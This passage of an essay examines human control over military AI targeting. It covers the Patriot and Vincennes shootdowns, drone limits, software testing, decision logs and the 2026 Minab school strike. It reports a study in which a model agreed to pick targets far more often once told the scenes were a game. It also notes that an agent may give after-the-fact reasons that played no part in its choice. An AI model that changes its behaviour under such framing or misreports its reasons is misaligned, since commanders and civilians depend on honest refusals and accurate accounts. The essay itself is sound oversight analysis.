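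Crews needed more than extra drills, however. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that soldiers moved on before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew fully automated in practice, whatever its mode.

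Patriot also did its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With some 60 batteries operating, the board reckoned that there could have been millions of sightings of friendly aircraft. If there were two million sightings, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, two such mistakes would be expected.

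The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees for most situations but makes an exception for an attack by many missiles at once, which would overwhelm operators trying to approve each shot.

### The Vincennes

In the Tornado case the software misled the crew. On the US warship Vincennes in 1988, the crew misread data that was mostly right.

Bode and Watts set out the sequence. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by civilian and military aircraft. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the Stark, whose captain had held his fire. The Navy had since given commanders more freedom to shoot. The airliner appeared on the Vincennes's radar at 10:47. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and sent warnings, which the pilots probably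 weren't tuned in to hear. At 10:51 the captain decided to fire.

Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, couldn't tell one type of aircraft from another, so Kahn and colleagues go too far in saying that it had identified an airliner. But it did correctly show how the aircraft was flying. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew believed the aircraft was flying at fighter speed and descending to attack, when it was actually flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor.

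The display had made one of these mistakes easier. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anybody who looked up 4474 would have seen a descending aircraft. The captain didn't know about the change, and a senior officer who could have checked the altitude didn't. The Navy later spent seven years on research that led to changes in the displays.

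The frigate Sides was nearby and had the same radar data. Its captain decided that the aircraft wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft and held fire. He wasn't in a gunfight at the time, which must have made the decision easier.

This crew had four minutes, four times as long as the Patriot crew, and still made the wrong decision, so meeting the veto condition doesn't guarantee a good one. In both cases, people outside the immediate danger had a better view, at the Patriot's battalion headquarters in one case and on the Sides in the other. Requiring a crew to ask one such outsider before firing at an aircraft, unless impact is seconds away, might have prevented both shootdowns, though the Patriot crew in Kuwait would have needed a working radio.

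### When the weapon goes looking

A ship's defences respond to attacks, while an offensive weapon that selects its own targets goes out to find them. US policy rightly puts most of these offensive weapons through a stricter review. CNAS compares several weapons that could use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars.

The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Israeli-made Harpy circles for over two and a half hours searching a wide area for any radar, then dives into it. A HARM operator can consider whether the chosen radar is in a town, while a Harpy operator can only judge whether attacking radars in the area is acceptable in general. A reusable drone carrying several missiles could repeat the same mistake with each one.

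CNAS uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon can do before somebody corrects it. It depends on the warhead, the number of shots, their speed, the weapon's reach and the delay before correction. Copies of the same software share its flaws, so if the admiral's ten drones over the coast carry two missiles each, one flaw could in principle produce 20 wrong strikes.

The veto over those drones depends on a radio link, which Tarsk will try to jam, so the admiral has to decide beforehand what a drone does when it loses the link. If it flies home, Tarsk can drive the drones away by jamming them. If it keeps watching but holds its fire, a launcher may escape. If it carries on attacking, no human can stop it while the link is jammed. Planners who expect jamming shouldn't count the veto as a safeguard.

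### Swarms and plain language

The Defense Innovation Unit, which also runs Thunderforge, has offered a prize for "orchestrator" software that would let people direct groups of drones in plain language. This could help a busy commander, who can't steer ten aircraft by hand and may not know each maker's controls. But the software would also translate her words into the limits on what the drones may do.

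Suppose the admiral says, "Keep launchers off the coast road until the convoy is through." She hasn't said how far from the road the drones may look, what counts as a launcher, whether they may fire or only watch, or what happens if the convoy turns back. A language model can fill these gaps in a second, but it might fill them differently the next time. The software should therefore turn her sentence into a fixed form, with a boundary on a map, a clock time, a list of target types and a maximum number of shots. She should check and sign the form, and a conventional program on each drone should enforce only the signed form, not her original sentence.

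A person supervising many drones may not have time to check each alert. If she has 50 drones and each does something worth checking every ten minutes, she gets five alerts a minute, which leaves 12 seconds for each. If a check takes 22 seconds, as in the missile example, she can manage about 27 drones, and only if the alerts are evenly spaced. In practice they will cluster, because a convoy or an air raid will set off many at once.

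The Pentagon is organising itself to field drones and robots in very large numbers. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to build them and supply them to all the US forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes the command as part of a shift from expensive weapons to cheap, AI-driven ones, and cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

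A memo of 30 November, which Vincent reported in December, required officials to send the forces guidance by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but the memo adds that without it, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The memo's mission statement is about fielding affordable unmanned systems quickly and in quantity. The item most relevant to supervision is a requirement that the officials also direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. Patriot crews lost their skills partly because the Army kept moving them to other jobs, so creating a career in supervising autonomous weapons could do more good than adding another warning to a screen. That depends on whether the services train people to recognise bad engagements or mainly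 to keep drones flying.

### Why the limits weaken near civilians

The frigate's settings define targets by their behaviour, and very few harmless things fly towards a warship just above the waves at 200 metres a second. On the coast road, the drones' settings have to define targets by their appearance, and refrigerated lorries fit the same description as launchers.

The captain can also expect the patch of sea to stay much the same for four hours, but a road fills up when the fish market opens. The law requires somebody to weigh the harm to civilians against the value of the target, and nobody can do that for a bus that hasn't set off yet.

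Holding fire is also less dangerous when the target is a launcher on the road. If the frigate's defences fire too late, the missile hits the ship, whereas a drone that waits for permission may let the launcher escape or fire later at a ship that still has its own defences. That can be serious, but there is usually more time to ask for permission.

Being at sea doesn't guarantee a crew enough time to decide. Aegis's long-range radar was supposed to give the crew of the Vincennes more time, but the ship was so close to an airport that it lost much of that advantage. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into a wider range of settings than older, more limited systems, rather than autonomy itself. It calls for Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement. Patriot's history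 supports the argument about settings, since an automatic mode suited to the edge of space worked badly among thousands of friendly aircraft.

### Limits that don't need a radio

Limiting where and for how long a weapon can operate reduces the number of civilians and civilian objects it could attack by mistake. Suppose 200 civilian vehicles an hour use the coast road, and the drones' software would wrongly attack one in 1,000. The expected number of wrong strikes is 0.6 over three hours but 0.1 over half an hour, even though the software is no more accurate.

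A boundary has to apply to the target as well as the drone, or a drone inside the area could fire at something outside it. It also depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. If jamming of satellite navigation can throw that estimate off by 300 metres, the boundary should be at least 300 metres further from the town, plus the reach of the blast.

A recall order works only while the communications link does, and CNAS warns that it may be impossible to recall Harpies already in the air. Automatic expiry is more dependable because it needs only an onboard clock. In the strictest version, permission to fire lapses after a short period, say ten minutes, unless a person renews it. If Tarsk jams the link, the drones can fire unsupervised for at most ten minutes, but Tarsk can also disarm them by jamming the link for that long.

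The admiral should accept that drawback for drones hunting launchers near a town. Accepting it for the frigate's defences would make no sense, because they could lapse while a missile is in the air. The frigate's crew is also on board and can switch them off without a radio.

Renewals can become a habit, so the renewal screen should show what the drones have attacked since the last renewal, with pictures. The admiral could also require a pause after the first strike until somebody has looked at the result. With ten identical drones, this pause might do more good than any other limit, as long as it applies to the whole group. Without a link, the drones can't signal one another that the first strike has happened, so the only safe rule is that a drone stops firing when it loses contact.

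Expiry also leaves an armed drone in the air. A reusable drone can fly home, but a single-use one has to come down somewhere. The admiral should choose that place before launch, and on this coast it should be an empty patch of sea.

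## Testing before use and investigation after a strike

A drone that loses its radio link holds its fire only if its software works as the designers intended, and the admiral can't check that once the link is lost. Her other safeguards, from the label on the vehicle to the map check on the shed, also depend on software. Her staff can test the software for faults before it is used, or investigators can look for them after a strike.

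### What to test, and when

Testers should start with the software alone, counting the detection model's mistakes on new images from the coast where it will work. The number of images limits how low an error rate they can show. If the model correctly rejects 300 refrigerated lorries in a row, they can be about 95% confident that it would mislabel fewer than 1% of similar lorries. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 lorries without a mistake.

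Even an excellent model can contribute to bad strikes if staff misunderstand what it does, so the next test should include the officers who will use the software. They should work through a realistic queue with planted errors, including out-of-date records, at the pace and for the hours planned for the war. They should also work through a similar queue with their old tools, because software that lets six errors through is an improvement if the old method let through ten.

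Both results go out of date when developers change the model or staff load new data. A full exercise can take weeks to organise, while Hegseth wants the newest models within 30 days of release. A workable compromise would be to rerun a few thousand stored cases after every change, have a handful of officers work through a morning's queue if the results differ, and run the full exercise only when developers replace the underlying model. The developers must never see the stored cases, or they could tune the model to pass.

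The Cove reports that scholars disagree on whether decision-support software needs another legal review when its model is updated, retrained or replaced. It recommends that the Australian Department of Defence publish a rule on which changes require a new review.

### Why agents are harder to test

A tester can run a classifier on 10,000 labelled images overnight and count the wrong labels, but there is no such answer key for an AI agent's work. An agent that makes ten choices in a run, each from four possible next steps, can take more than a million routes. Many will be sensible, and experts may disagree about some of the rest.

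Rare failures are also easy to miss. Suppose an agent skips the no-strike check once in 200 runs. A tester who reviews 20 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure, and needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance. A simple program can detect whether the agent consulted the list, but a person has to judge whether the agent was right to drop the vehicle under the fishing net. At 15 minutes a run, reviewing 600 runs would take 150 hours.

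The wording of a task affects a model's behaviour, as it did in the crisis games. Vals AI, a San Francisco start-up that evaluates models, asked 14 current models to pick out targets in simulated and real drone images. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian report on the study, GPT-6 Astra cooperated in 6% of ordinary trials and in 92% when the researchers told it the scenes came from a computer game. A tester who used only one description would have badly misjudged the model.

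Developers can make an agent easier to test by limiting what it can do. An agent that can only search images of a single harbour can fail in fewer ways than one that can also move drones and edit the target list.

### Fewer people to do the checking

Congress created the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would judge whether weapons work in the hands of troops. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The cut leaves fewer independent people to question the armed services' test results, though Maven and Agent Network may still have been tested, because the services have their own testers.

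The department cut its civilian-protection staff more deeply. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine at the start of 2025, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, which relies on reporting by The Intercept. The wider programme began in 2022. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes its methods as real-time mapping of where civilians are and closer analysis of risks before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that keeping the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed.

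The New Republic reports that a defence official claimed Maven now offers a "better layer of protection". Software could plausibly do some of the mapping better than a small office, but the official's claim needs test results to support it, and the department has not published any.

### The school at Minab

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that had once been inside the base.

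The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the American military's deadliest targeting error for children this century. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) attributes a toll of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials, a figure Iranian state media also use. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180 deaths and quoted an Iranian-American journalist who said that nobody outside the government had confirmed them. The US government had not confirmed a toll either.

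Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces were responsible. On 13 March Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. That month The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a separate intelligence review had stalled.

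Crust News, a small outlet citing Bloomberg, reported in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) that Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the main report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The report did not appear to be public two weeks after the vote, when *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined the available evidence on whether the strike was lawful.

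The known findings therefore come from officials who took part in the investigation and spoke anonymously. They described a "cascade of preventable failures". The US database still listed the site as an IRGC facility, although walls had separated it from the base by 2017 and the school had its own website. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Planners had little time to finalise the targets because the administration wanted an overwhelming first day.

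No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had also decided not to involve the specialists. Such a review wasn't mandatory, though it had become routine, and the officials couldn't say whether it would have caught the mistake.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old satellite image which didn't show the school. This remains puzzling because a commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The military's image may have been less clear, or the people who looked at it may have seen what they expected to see from the database.

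UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that the investigators also found the school was "the intended point of impact". The missiles therefore hit where they were aimed, but those who approved the strike may not have known the building was a school. Adm. Brad Cooper told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

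### What is known about AI's part

The officials said staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven helped reduce much of that work to minutes. Some Central Command staff also relied too heavily on the software's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

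The human-made database already identified the school as a military site, and nobody has publicly shown that a model did too. It is unclear how much of the recommendation came from a model's ranking or how long anyone spent on the file. Military Times reports that Claude, inside Maven, ranks targets and drafts legal justifications, but no public evidence shows whether it did either for Minab. The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack.

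The error arose because people failed to correct the record and staff thought the software was doing a check that it wasn't doing. Former military officials have argued that humans, not AI, were to blame. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If this and the account of the staff's belief are both accurate, some staff had left the check to Maven while Palantir considered it somebody else's job.

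Testing the software alone might never have exposed this, but a test with people could have done so in an afternoon by adding a few out-of-date records to the queue and checking who noticed.

After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some. The feature is useful, but it also gives staff more reason to leave the check to Maven, so they need to know how many old records it misses.

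Vals AI also asked its models to mark or rank military targets on recent satellite images of Minab, one of which showed children in the playground. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the school in 69% of ordinary trials, according to the Ukrainian report *Це доступно кожному* from 24tv.ua. Anthropic called the results unacceptable, said that such use breaks its rules and promised further safeguards. The researchers tested commercial models rather than military versions, and asking a model to find targets encourages it to name some. Asking for signs of civilian use might have produced much better results. Still, a force can't assume that a new image and a new model would have saved the school.

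### Somalia before and after Maven

Researchers can't tell from a single strike, such as Minab, whether AI changes the number of civilians killed, so they need to compare many. Airwars and The Intercept tried this in November 2026 with an analysis of the US campaign in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that US special forces there received Maven's detection software in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces.

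The figures in the first three rows come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis. The last row is calculated by division.

| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
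| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the earlier period had only about nine such strikes, so the increase could be due to chance.

The comparison can't separate Maven's effect from that of other changes. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that US forces could then attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, rather than only people who threatened the United States. According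 to Informed Comment (2018), the general in charge said he would keep the near-certainty rule anyway, so it isn't clear how much practice changed.

The new rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period also includes some of their effect. Strikes were also already increasing. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) counted 35 in 2017, when Maven was in Somalia for a month at most, and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The special operators who first received Maven in Somalia disconnected it, so it may have played no part in many of the later strikes.

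Shabibi acknowledges the other causes, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He concludes, more modestly, that there is no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm. That is fair, but the same data contain no good evidence that it increased harm per strike. If Maven helped find more targets, as its designers intended, it could have contributed to the deaths without making any single strike less accurate.

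Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article contains no reply from the Pentagon.

One case in the analysis shows more clearly how a detection can contribute to a death. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. He says they were driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's detection of a vehicle was correct, but the public record doesn't show how anyone judged whether the vehicle was hostile.

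### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses spoke about the difficulty of proving what happened before a strike at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members that holds hearings but doesn't write laws. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Oliverio reports. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a compressed kill chain makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real discernment.

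Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate should focus less on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. He said that a small change in the input can produce a very different output, and that a complex system's recommendations are harder to reconstruct.

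Chapa's questions are the most practical from the hearing, because a tester can answer the first two before a war. Answering the third depends on what the software records.

### What a decision log must hold

Suppose the vehicle beside the fish-packing shed was a refrigerated lorry after all, and months later an investigator wants to know why the officer approved the strike at minute 27. He would learn very little from her signature and the final summary.

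| Record | What the investigator needs to find | Tarsk example |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Which images and records the system held at that moment, and when sensors collected them | The shed's entry was four years old |
| Model version | Which models and instructions were running | Developers had retrained the detection model the night before |
| Options shown | What was on the officer's screen, in what order | The launcher label came first, and the blurred frame was two clicks away |
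| Options discarded | What the software or staff dropped, and why | The agent rejected a second image because of cloud |
| Time spent | When each person opened the file, which parts they viewed and when they decided | She had the summary open for 70 seconds and never opened the frame |
| Changes made | Who altered a label, weight, threshold or warning radius | A clerk cut the radius from 500 metres to 50 at dawn |

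A conventional program should log events as they happen, because an AI agent asked afterwards why it discarded an image may give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice. The force also needs to keep a working copy of each model, including commercial models that the supplier later withdraws, and its contracts must allow this.

The investigator can run the case again with the old model and data. He can change the shed's entry to "unknown", for example, and see whether the system still recommends the target. Because an agent's runs vary, he might have to do this fifty times. The reruns can show which facts the original recommendation depended on, though they won't fully explain it.

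The Cove proposes a version that a small unit could start using now. Before a strike, the operator would state the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and where the data came from, and the commander would acknowledge each aloud. After the strike, the unit would record the model, the score, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data.

A log of time spent could also do harm. Reviewers will hurry if superiors use it to find slow officers, and will leave files open while they do something else if it is used to find fast ones. The individual timings should therefore go to investigators and testers, not to whoever manages the queue. Even then, a file being open for 70 seconds doesn't prove that the reviewer spent all that time thinking about it.

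### Who answers for the mistake

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If the officer honestly and reasonably believed that the lorry was a launcher, she probably hasn't committed one either, and in that case the admiral had no crime to prevent. The United States would still be responsible for what its forces did, and the admiral for her own precautions.

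Even when no crime has been committed, military discipline and public anger tend to fall on the person nearest the strike. The Cove's commander has to take responsibility for recommendations from a system that he or she didn't build or review and can't fully audit. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash, which protects the system and its suppliers.

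Excusing the last person to approve a target would also be a mistake. If she knows nobody will blame her, she has less reason to open the blurred frame. She should answer for the checks she had the time and means to make. The people who bought the system, set the pace or removed the specialists should answer for the rest. At Minab, that would mean asking who approved the target, who chose the deadline and who was supposed to connect the 2019 warning to the main database.

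Judging the approving officer is hard without a standard. The Cove argues that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet specify what a commander must do when AI has written the recommendation. The defence department's policy of March 2026 gives principles but no procedure, and an officer working with allies may end up following whatever standard the allies built into the tool. The Cove suggests a rule for each combination of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for AI, which makes 45 rules, but doesn't propose wording for any of them.

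The law still applies in the meantime, because a court can ask what a reasonable commander would have done. But the officer would learn what counted as reasonable only after the strike. Even a short written standard, such as always viewing the original image before a strike in a town, would be fairer to her and to the people in the shed.

### Learning more slowly than striking

A fast campaign can repeat a mistake many times before anyone understands it:

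strikes before a correction = strikes per day × days until the correction

Even if staff had diagnosed the Minab error in 12 hours, about 500 more strikes would have taken place by then at the first day's pace in Iran. At 400 strikes a day, 2,800 more strikes would take place during a correction that takes a week.

Most of those strikes wouldn't have shared the fault, but if one record in 500 had been out of date in the same way, five or six of the 2,800 would have. The admiral's staff could be repeating a mistake that one of their own analysts had already explained.

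Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave civilian harm, to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. One objection is that a general pause would give the enemy time to recover and could lead to deaths elsewhere. A narrower rule would avoid most of that. After a strike like Minab, the force could suspend strikes only on targets whose use nobody had confirmed in the past year. If there were 300 such targets and each took 30 minutes to check, 15 people could check them all in a ten-hour day. The force could find those targets quickly only if its records showed the true age of the evidence.

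Inquiries into civilian deaths usually take far longer. AFRICOM confirmed strikes near Jamaame, in southern Somalia, on 14 and 15 November 2025, and took at least ten months to announce its assessment of reports that 10 to 12 civilians had died. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports that the evidence didn't meet AFRICOM's standard, which requires responsibility to be more likely than not. AFRICOM didn't say whether it had interviewed any witnesses.

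That standard may be reasonable for deciding who is responsible, but it is too high for deciding which strikes to learn from. If there is a one-in-three chance that a strike killed ten civilians, the people who maintain the software should look at the case that week, even if nobody ever proves it.
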